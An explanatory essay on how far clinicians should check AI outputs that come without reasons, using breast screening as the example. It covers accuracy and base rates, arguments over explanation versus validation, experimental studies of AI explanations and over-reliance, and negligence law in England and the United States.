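# How much a clinician should check an AI output that comes without an explanation

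## What it means to check an AI output that gives no reasons

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness and recommend treatment. Many of these systems return a score, flag or recommendation without giving reasons. A clinician can ask a colleague why they suspect cancer and compare the answer with the image. Without an explanation from the software, the clinician has to find another way to check whether the result is right for the patient, and decide how much time to spend doing so. Breast screening is a good place to study this problem because many programmes already have two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and have rules for what happens when they disagree.

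Suppose a 58-year-old woman without symptoms has a routine mammogram. Software draws a box around a small area of her left breast and gives the examination its highest score, without giving a reason. Real products, such as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara 2.1.0, work much like this. Transpara 2.1.0, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in November 2024, marks suspicious spots, scores each one from 1 to 100, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10 (FDA, 2024).

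The person reading the mammogram knows where to look, and she can compare the spot with the woman's earlier mammograms and look up how the product did in tests. She can also find out that a 10 means a lower risk than it seems to. The score is a rank, and the software aims to spread examinations evenly over the ten scores, as *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* describes for an earlier version. About 100 in every 1,000 women therefore get a 10. If 6 in 1,000 have cancer, a woman with a 10 has at most about a 6% chance of having it.

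She cannot find out what about the spot raised the score. It may have been the shape of some specks of calcium, or a change since the last examination (version 2.1.0 adjusts its marks when it has earlier images to compare). In England, the national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, requires a human reader who wants a woman called back to enter a reason in the records system. The next reader can look at the image and disagree with that reason.

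An unexplained output is an AI result that comes without reasons a clinician can examine and test, even if it includes a heat map or a marked region. The box in the example shows a location but not the reason for the result. Reliance means acting on an output or letting it change a decision. Checking, or verification, is anything a clinician does before acting to find out whether the output is right for this patient.

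### Complexity, secrecy and explanations that may be false

People use "black box" for several situations that have different remedies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret.

Image-reading AI is usually hard to explain because it is so complex. Training adjusts the internal numbers of a large network until its outputs match known diagnoses. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why this patch of this breast scored 87. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses "opaque" in this sense.

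Secrecy depends on what the vendor chooses to publish, and a secret model may be quite simple. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending and that is about as accurate as three simple rules about age and past crimes. In medicine the missing information is often basic evidence about performance. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices and found that 24% reported sensitivity, 6% reported positive predictive value and under 5% reported the demographic make-up of the test population. Among the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth came with complete sensitivity and specificity figures, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A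 vendor could supply all of this information in a good data sheet, but that would not explain why a model drew a box on a particular mammogram.

Some outputs come with an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the output. The most common kind of explanation is the heat map, a coloured overlay of the image areas that supposedly mattered most. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Holm points out that the clinician also has to guess what mattered about the highlighted area, and will probably guess whatever she would have noticed herself.

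Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, judge an explanation by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what an expert would point to, and its fidelity, which is how well it matches what the model did. Working at the FDA with synthetic mammograms, they erased the region that a heat map had marked hottest and ran the image through the model again. In the examples they show, the prediction did not change, so it cannot have rested on that region alone. Heat maps can also have poor plausibility. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which the peak of the heat map fell on the lesion only 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the method. None of the 14 studies in that review tested whether explanations helped anyone read mammograms.

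Written reasons have the same weakness. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) tested two medical models that write out their reasoning about an image before answering. They changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, made the model continue from the altered text, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 73.5% of cases for one model and 61.6% for the other. Swapping left for right had the least effect, which makes the text a poor guide to which side the problem is on. Both models are openly available and were answering questions about head, chest and abdominal images, so the percentages do not carry over to a mammography product, but the results suggest that even fluent reasons need checking.

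### From mammogram to diagnosis

England invites women for screening every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. In 2024/25 the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). Two trained readers judge each mammogram. This is called double reading, and most European countries practise it, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. In blinded reading, the second reader does not see the first reader's decision. The English records system offers blinding as an option, though the second reader can still learn the first opinion from the paperwork.

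Two readings are discordant when one reader calls a case suspicious and the other does not. Arbitration then settles whether to recall the woman for further tests. In England, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates, and some services also arbitrate cases that both readers found suspicious, to limit recalls. In Norway, two radiologists independently score each examination from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either sends it to a consensus meeting (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*).

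A woman recalled after screening goes to an assessment clinic for more imaging, a physical examination and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that English services referred 68,664 women in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, or about 24%. Some women with a negative screen do have cancer. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and Norway records 1.8 of them per 1,000 examinations.

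### A thousand women

Suppose 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, which is close to the Norwegian rate of detection. Sensitivity is the share of the 6 that a reader or a system flags, and specificity is the share of the other 994 that it does not flag. In the company's own test on ordinary digital mammograms, Transpara reached a sensitivity of 80.8% at a specificity of 97%. At those rates, it would flag about 5 of the 6 women with cancer and about 30 of the 994 without it. Only 5 of the 35 flagged women would have cancer, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have the disease, is 14%. The remaining cancer would be among the 965 women who were not flagged.

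Whoever sets up the system chooses its operating point, the score above which it flags a case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for instance, used a threshold of 40 on another product's 100-point scale because an earlier study had matched that value to the specificity of an average screening radiologist. The FDA summary gives Transpara's results at three operating points, and applying them to the thousand women shows how much the choice matters.

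| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cancers flagged (of 6) | Healthy women flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 80.8% | 4.8 | 30 | 14% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 5.7 | 199 | 2.8% |
| 70% | 97.4% | 5.8 | 298 | 1.9% |

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. The company's test set had a high proportion of cancers (750 in 5,730 examinations). At the 97% setting, about 80% of the software's flags would have been correct in that set, compared with 14% among the thousand women. A clinician who reads that a product's flags are usually correct should check which population that claim is based on.

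These figures describe the software alone. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a whole screening procedure, in which people read the mammograms and make the decisions. Among 105,934 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. At that specificity, about 15 of the thousand women would be recalled needlessly.

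### What there is to check

A clinician can check the input, the output, the system's track record or the action that follows, and checking one of these does not cover the others.

A clinician can check the input without knowing how the AI works. This check comes first because an error in the input invalidates everything after it. Mammogram readers in England must confirm that the paperwork, the records system and the image workstation all show the same woman. Software can cause similar errors, and the recalls that Lin and colleagues list include products that could flip an image or bring up a different patient when comparing scans. The image must also be good enough to read, and the product must be intended for that type of patient and machine. Transpara, for example, is for women attending screening, on compatible equipment.

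Checking the output means looking at the marked spot again or getting new evidence about it. Martiniussen and colleagues had two radiologists review 120 mammography examinations that two AI systems had both scored in their top 5%, all from women who turned out not to have cancer. The systems had mostly marked specks of calcium, and never a spiculated mass, the star-shaped lump that was the most frequent sign in a matching set of real cancers. So a clinician can learn a good deal from looking at the marked area without knowing why the system marked it. Having earlier mammograms to compare seems to help. The radiologists called 93% of the examinations normal when they had earlier mammograms, compared with 58% in a different set of women who had none available. They knew that no cancer was present, so a clinician in ordinary practice would probably be less sure. Looking again is also limited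 because it relies on the same image, while an ultrasound or a biopsy provides new evidence.

The track record is how often the system has been right, on which patients and at which operating point. One reader can hardly judge this from experience. Under the English guidance, readers should report at least 4,000 screening cases a year, which would contain 24 cancers at a rate of 6 per 1,000. A system with 80% sensitivity would flag about 19 of them and one with 70% about 17. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, and some missed cancers would only be found years later. A screening service or a regulator can pool enough cases, but may not have done so. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a census of the devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025, found only three that had been tested on patient outcomes.

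The action needs its own check because a correct output does not settle what to do. Holm argues that a treatment decision always includes the patient's values, which no prediction supplies. It also includes facts the software never received, such as a lump the woman mentioned to the radiographer. The stakes also differ between actions. A flag that is wrong six times in seven might still justify a recall, since the clinic will gather independent evidence before anyone operates, but it would not justify removing a breast.

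### The question in its exact form

"Should clinicians check AI?" is too vague to answer unless we specify how much effort a clinician should put into checking, what kind of checking is needed, which cases need it, and who is responsible for it.

The example of the thousand women shows why the parts of checking have to stay separate. Spending an extra minute on every flagged mammogram takes 35 minutes in total and can only remove false alarms. Only extra time on the unflagged mammograms could find the cancer the AI missed, and a minute on each takes 16 hours. Neither check establishes the AI's track record, which is the service's job. The individual reader's duty depends partly on the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.

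Two popular short answers are to always check and to trust a validated tool. Both accompanied the launch of Edith, a British trial of AI in breast screening that will include nearly 700,000 women. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the national clinical director for cancer promises that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* uses similar language about AI for chest X-rays, with clinicians "firmly in control". The second answer appears in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, which quotes the screening researcher Sian Taylor-Phillips as saying that the team had "rigorously tested four AI systems for accuracy".

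Both statements may well be true, but a reader looking at the boxed mammogram still would not know what to do. A rule that a specialist must see every scan doesn't specify whether she looks before or after the box appears, whether she opens the earlier images, or what she should do if she looks hard and sees nothing. She could satisfy the rule with a glance, or while simply agreeing with the machine. People often accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to a different conclusion, a tendency called automation bias.

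Trusting the validated tool doesn't solve the problem either, because it cannot mean believing each flag. If the system performs among the thousand women exactly as it did in validation, 30 of its 35 flags will be false. Philosophers also dispute whether validation without an explanation can justify relying on an output at all. Transpara's clearance carries a warning that physicians should not base decisions solely on its analysis, but they must still work out what else to use. The Edith trial will help determine how much human reading is needed by testing whether, for most images, one specialist with the AI can do the work that now takes two.

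## Deciding whether an unexplained output may be relied on at all

Suppose the software that drew a box on the 58-year-old woman's mammogram has passed every test its regulator could set, but gives no reason for the box. Holm describes two opposing views on whether a clinician may use its output. On the Explanation View, the clinician is justified in using it only if she is offered an explanation, generated after the fact, that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to medical drugs and devices.

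Under the Explanation View, a clinician must have an explanation to rely on an output, whereas under the Validation View, validation is enough by itself. The two views conflict only over validated systems that give no explanation. They could both be wrong, since validation might be enough for some decisions but not for others. Holm's position is close to this.

### The case for validation

The argument for the Validation View starts from the way doctors use drugs:

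1. Doctors may prescribe a drug when good trials show that it works and is safe, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. The trials are what justify the prescription, and a theory about the mechanism adds little.
3. An AI system can go through equally rigorous trials.
4. So a clinician may use the output of a system that has passed them without knowing why the system produced it.

Doctors do prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject, and the examples they quote include acetaminophen (paracetamol) and the diabetes drug metformin. The claim that trials matter more than mechanisms comes from the philosopher Alex John London, whom they quote at length. London argues that opaque decisions are routine in medicine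 because little is known about the causes of many diseases, and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that this theory was false.

Other defenders of validation criticise the explanations that AI systems now offer. Holm discusses a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that raises two problems. The first is the "interpretability gap", which arises because a heat map leaves the clinician to guess what the system responded to. A warm patch over a suspicious lump looks as if the system flagged the lump, even if it responded to something else in the same area. The second is poor fidelity, which gives clinicians a false sense that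 they understand the system. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers tested each system on many different populations and showed that it improves patients' health without disadvantaging marginalised groups.

Holm replies that written labels could narrow the interpretability gap, and that a simplified account can still be explanatory. The ideal gas law doesn't describe any real gas exactly, but it helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison is fair, but scientists have tested the gas law and know when it breaks down. Heat maps have no comparable record of testing, and the FDA experiment with synthetic mammograms gives reason to doubt their fidelity. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of a tested scientific model. Holm therefore shows that good explanations are possible in principle, but does not answer the criticism of current methods.

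### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug trial gives a doctor the odds for patients like hers. Suppose a drug cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 10% to 7% in a trial. Three in every hundred patients who take it will avoid a stroke they would otherwise have had that year, but no test can identify them in advance, so the doctor and the patient have to accept the odds.

An AI flag concerns something that is already true or false. The woman either has cancer today or does not, and a biopsy can usually show which. Validation shows that about 14% of the flagged women in the earlier example have cancer. That can justify recalling them, much as a trial can justify a prescription, but it is no reason to believe that this woman has cancer. The drug analogy therefore supports acting on a probability when it is high enough to justify the action. It offers little guidance on whether to gather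 more evidence first, because the doctor prescribing the stroke drug cannot do so.

A drug's effect in trials also usually carries over to ordinary care, while a model's accuracy can fall in another hospital in the same city, as critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out. Their example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Staff could see that failure, but they would have more trouble noticing a loss of accuracy on images that the system accepted.

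Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They argue that she needs information about how the developer built and tested the model, which an explanation of each output would not supply. This is a good answer, but Lin and colleagues found that public device summaries seldom describe the test population. Demographics would not have revealed the bad lighting either. A hospital can find that kind of problem only by testing the system on its own equipment.

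AI systems may be able to go through trials as rigorous as those for drugs, but the census described earlier found hardly any devices that had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Nearly all cleared products therefore fall short of the standard that Ghassemi and colleagues propose. Someone who holds the Validation View can conclude that clinicians should not yet rely on these products, or can accept a weaker standard, such as accuracy on stored images. The weaker standard may be reasonable, but the comparison with drug trials no longer supports it.

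### The case for explanation

Holm's argument for explanations comes from shared decision-making, in which the patient and the clinician discuss the options and choose together. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence-based medicine combines the best evidence with the clinician's expertise and the patient's values.
2. Respecting the patient's values means deciding together, using the same information.
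3. To do that, the clinician has to be able to tell the patient why one option looks better than another.
4. A validated recommendation without an explanation does not equip her to do so.
5. So validation is not enough for shared decisions.

Holm illustrates this with a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the expected side effects. If the patient asks why this would work better than a smaller operation, the clinician can only reply that the system is usually right.

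Much depends on what the patient wants to know. If she is asking how likely the cancer is to return after each operation, a system could report those figures without revealing how it calculated them, and good studies could show that they are accurate. Several authors in Blackman and Veerapen's review make a similar point about informed consent, which has always required an account of risks and benefits but never of mechanisms.

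But she may also be asking whether the recommendation depends on something about her. Her record might wrongly list an inherited mutation that raises her risk of cancer. Outcome figures would not reveal the mistake, but an explanation that mentioned the mutation would let her correct it. Holm's argument is strongest in cases like this.

Blackman and Veerapen think explanations are unnecessary here too. They argue that a clinician who has other grounds for the treatment can explain those to the patient, and that a clinician who has none could not judge the system's explanation anyway. They overlook the clinician who knows what a mutation implies but has not noticed it in the patient's record. She could judge an explanation that mentioned the mutation, and would not have considered the mutation without it.

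Holm limits the claim to decisions that patients and clinicians ought to share, and accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough for a clinician to defer to a system. Recalling a woman for an ultrasound looks like one of those cases, because she can decline and a doctor can later explain what the ultrasound showed.

### Other medical judgements without full explanations

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus on whether explanations are necessary, and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that they are, and compare unexplained outputs with judgements that medicine already accepts. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors also make diagnoses of exclusion, by ruling out the alternatives, and call a disease idiopathic when nobody knows its cause. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients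 have at least one symptom that never receives a biomedical explanation. Blackman and Veerapen suspect that asking more of AI is a double standard if patients can consent to treatment in these circumstances.

The comparison counts against the view that consent requires a causal account of the illness, but it is weaker when applied to the judgement itself. A doctor who makes a diagnosis of exclusion can list what she ruled out and how, so a colleague can notice a missing test. Members of a guideline panel can explain their opinion, but nobody can question a neural network's score in the same way.

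They argue more persuasively that critics often confuse using an opaque system with letting it decide alone. They find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but think a clinician may use an unexplained output alongside everything else she knows. She can then give the patient her own reasons. This defence works only if she has checked the case herself and has reasons to give.

Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* defends a standard of care that does not require interpretable models, meaning models simple enough for people to follow. Mishra addresses three of the main objections to opaque models: clinicians cannot know when to defer to them, they undermine shared decisions, and they leave nobody properly accountable. For each, Mishra argues either that there is no real ethical problem or that something other than an explanation can solve it. Insisting on simpler models might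 also reduce accuracy, especially with images, although Rudin disputes this. Mishra aims to show that good care with opaque models is possible, and acknowledges that other objections remain. A hospital would still have to find out whether its own product and procedures provide such care.

Explanations may also matter more to developers than to treating clinicians. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough for everyday clinical decisions and that the best reason to want explanations is to improve future care. For example, a well-known pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma had done well after hospitals gave them intensive care. An engineer who sees that asthma lowers the score can investigate why before clinicians use the model.

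### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Many people want explanations because they expect clinicians to reject an output when the reason given for it is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and asked them whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from systematically biased models.

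When clinicians used a standard model with explanations, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the drop with explanations as 9.1 points. The clinicians had a fair chance to notice the problem. The explanations highlighted features such as low bone density, which has no bearing on why someone cannot breathe, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

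Later research on medical images gives little reason to be more optimistic about heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit and two found harm.

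In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a separate experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those heat maps by hand, so the result was not due to poor explanation software.

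Some explanation formats may do better. The two studies that found a safety benefit showed clinicians either similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis, but they involved only 16 and 10 clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, reports that 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. Balanced accuracy can rise because clinicians accept more good advice, even if they catch no more of the AI's errors.

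Language models can argue fluently for a diagnosis, and a written argument seems easier to examine than a coloured overlay. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, released in 2023. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses, and the third a step-by-step rationale. The rationale raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis.

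The researchers conclude that the rationale helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. But their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's diagnosis do not show this benefit over the plain diagnosis. The ranges in the table reflect whether the accompanying text was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
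| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when the model gave a rationale as when it gave a diagnosis alone. They followed correct diagnoses more often with a rationale, but the model was also right more often in those cases (80%, compared with 75% without one). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the rationale had no significant advantage. The evidence on errors is limited because the model gave a wrong diagnosis with a rationale in only four cases. Even so, the long list of possible diagnoses looks worse than a diagnosis alone.

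Errors in the rationale seem to have made little difference either. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the rationale contained errors and 90.8% when it did not. Even a radiologist who spots an error may not know what to do with it, because the error may have had no effect on the diagnosis. The experiment by Bhowal and Mahanta suggests that written reasons can misrepresent how a model reached its diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues also found that explanations from language models made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

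A system can also cite published evidence, which a physician can read. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

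The citations did help indicate whether the system was right. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most raters judged that at least one passage supported them, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But some physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the system. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they found the citations unsupportive, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported the system. These samples are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, the physicians had just read the passages in order to judge them, so in the 15 cases where they gave up a right answer after finding a citation supportive, they had not simply neglected to check.

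### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Experiments with mazes suggest why explanations often disappoint. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

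Researchers recruited 731 people online to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, left, up" took more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

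These were lay people solving puzzles, so we can infer little about clinicians from the size of the effects. But the pattern fits the medical results, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Anyone can see when a line drawn through a maze hits a wall, but a heat map over normal tissue contains no error that obvious. Comparing every sentence of a rationale with a scan may take as long as reading the scan.

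The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had a fairly easy check available, since relevant sentences were already highlighted for them. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without settling the question. A useful check must be easy and also likely to fail when the answer is wrong. "These specks of calcium are new since the last mammogram" would be a useful explanation, because a reader can open the earlier image and see whether the specks were there. It would be useful even if the software had not used that fact, since new specks are still evidence about the patient. So an explanation can help a clinician catch errors even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

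A flag is much easier to explain in this way than the absence of one. A flag can direct the reader to a place in the breast and a feature to look for. When the software finds nothing suspicious, there is no such place to show her, and she has to search the whole image to confirm the result. An explanation would therefore help least when the software has missed a cancer.

### How much checking each position requires

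If the Explanation View is right, an unexplained output can prompt a clinician to look at something but cannot count among her reasons for a decision. She has to find enough evidence in the images, the patient or further tests to justify the decision without it. She can do this for the 35 flagged women, since English readers already have to record a reason for each recall. For the unflagged women, she would have to read every mammogram in full, so the software would save her no reading. A product with explanations would nominally satisfy the view, but she would then have to check the explanations too, and she cannot tell whether they reflect what the system did.

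If the Validation View is right, most of the checking moves from the individual case to the system. The screening service has to confirm that the tests covered this version of the software, its operating point, and the local equipment and population. The reader still has to check the input, and how much more she should do depends on what the tests covered. The randomised trial described earlier supports using the software with as much human reading as the trial included. A service that cut the reading further would need new evidence.

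On Holm's intermediate position, the amount of checking depends on the decision. A quick look at the marked spot might be enough before a recall, while a recommendation to remove both breasts would require reasons that the clinician can defend and the patient can weigh. A negative screening result fits this scheme badly. The woman has no treatment to choose, so she can't claim an explanation on the grounds of shared decision-making, and the clinician could apparently defer to a validated system. But no biopsy follows a negative result, so a mistake might not be corrected. If the software missed a cancer and nobody else looks closely, she may learn of it only when she develops symptoms or has her next screen three years later.

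## What law and professional rules ask of the clinician who checks

Suppose the software finds nothing on a woman's mammogram, the reader agrees after a quick look, and a year later the woman notices a lump that proves to be cancer. If she sues, she has to show that the reader took less care than a reasonably competent reader would have, and that more care would have spared her some harm. Showing that the reader was wrong is not enough. This standard of care covers how carefully a clinician checks the software's output, but courts apply it only after someone has come to harm.

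### The reasonable clinician in England and the United States

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, traces the English negligence test to two cases. In one, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use either, and the hospital was not liable. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

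*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after doctors failed to intubate him. The House of Lords held that the professional opinion supporting a doctor must also have a logical basis, and found that it did in that case. Judges can therefore reject a common practice that has no logical basis. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the court found it indefensible not to refer a patient who faced a small chance of very serious harm.

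The American test is similar but varies by state. According to Price and colleagues (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, a doctor generally owes the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give with the resources available. Many states also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. When Price and colleagues wrote, no court had directly decided how AI changes the standard, so they and Berz are both inferring from general legal principles.

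### Following a wrong output and overriding a right one

Price and colleagues use a hypothetical migraine patient to show how American law would probably work. The standard treatment is Oldrug. Newdrug looks promising but can have severe side effects. Software recommends one of the two, and the doctor decides which to prescribe. If Oldrug harms the patient, the doctor is probably not liable, even if the software had correctly recommended Newdrug. If Newdrug harms the patient, the doctor is probably liable, even if she was following the software. Since the software's advice makes no difference to her liability, she has a reason to use it only to confirm what she would have done anyway.

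That example depends on a standard treatment that exists before anyone turns on the software. A mammogram has no such default, because the reader's job is to decide what the image shows. Courts in both countries would ask whether a competent reader could have reached the same conclusion after taking the same care.

If a mammogram reader follows a wrong AI flag, the woman has an unnecessary ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy. Competent readers recall many healthy women, so a needless recall is weak evidence of negligence. A surgeon who removed a breast because of the flag alone could not argue that competent surgeons often do the same.

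Following a wrong negative result is more dangerous for both the woman and the reader. If other experts say the cancer was plain to see, the reader will not be helped much by the fact that the software missed it too. The reader has a good defence, with or without the software, if the cancer was so faint that competent readers would often have missed it.

A reader who overrides a correct flag can also defend herself by showing that competent colleagues might have judged the spot harmless. But a court may expect more of her because of the flag. English courts take account of relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary, and a reader who has seen the box knows where to look. At the setting used in the earlier example, about 14% of flagged women have cancer. By the reasoning in *Marriott*, it would be hard to defend dismissing such a flag without opening the woman's earlier mammograms.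 The dismissal would be much easier to defend if the reader had compared the images, found the spot unchanged in six years, and recorded that.

A court may hold missing evidence against the party that should have recorded it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to take noise measurements that the law required, so the court treated the worker's evidence more generously. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing, but the defendant had no duty to keep it, and the court did not hold its absence against the defendant. Berz expects courts to apply the same principles to AI, and advises clinicians to record the output and how they weighed it.

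### When a clinician might have a duty to follow an AI

Berz's main question is whether a clinician can be negligent for declining to follow a system that outperforms the average doctor. Berz argues that better average performance is not enough, and that a duty to follow an output could arise only under these conditions:

1. Using the system was lawful and suitable for this patient. It needs regulatory approval, and the clinician must be using it for its intended purpose.
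2. A body with authority has endorsed it as part of good practice. In England this could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and devices work well enough to justify their cost. Widespread professional use could eventually take the place of a formal endorsement.
3. The clinician can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced this particular output.

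Even then, declining to follow the output would not automatically be negligent, but the clinician would have to give a clinical reason, such as a feature of the patient or a known weakness of the system. English courts already treat guidelines similarly. Following NICE guidance is strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from it is expected to explain why.

On this account, nobody has a duty to follow an unexplained output, because it fails the third condition. But Berz accepts heat maps and similar tools as ways to meet that condition, and heat maps can misrepresent what a system did, as the FDA experiment with synthetic mammograms suggested. A vendor could apparently help create a duty to follow its product by adding a misleading heat map. The condition makes more sense if it requires a reason that the clinician can test against the patient.

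Berz also considers clinicians who do follow an AI. In Berz's example, a tool for the early detection of brain tumours fails to flag one, the doctor orders no further tests, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. Relying on it might be unreasonable if the doctor had ignored the manufacturer's instructions, if nobody had validated the tool on patients like this one, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour.

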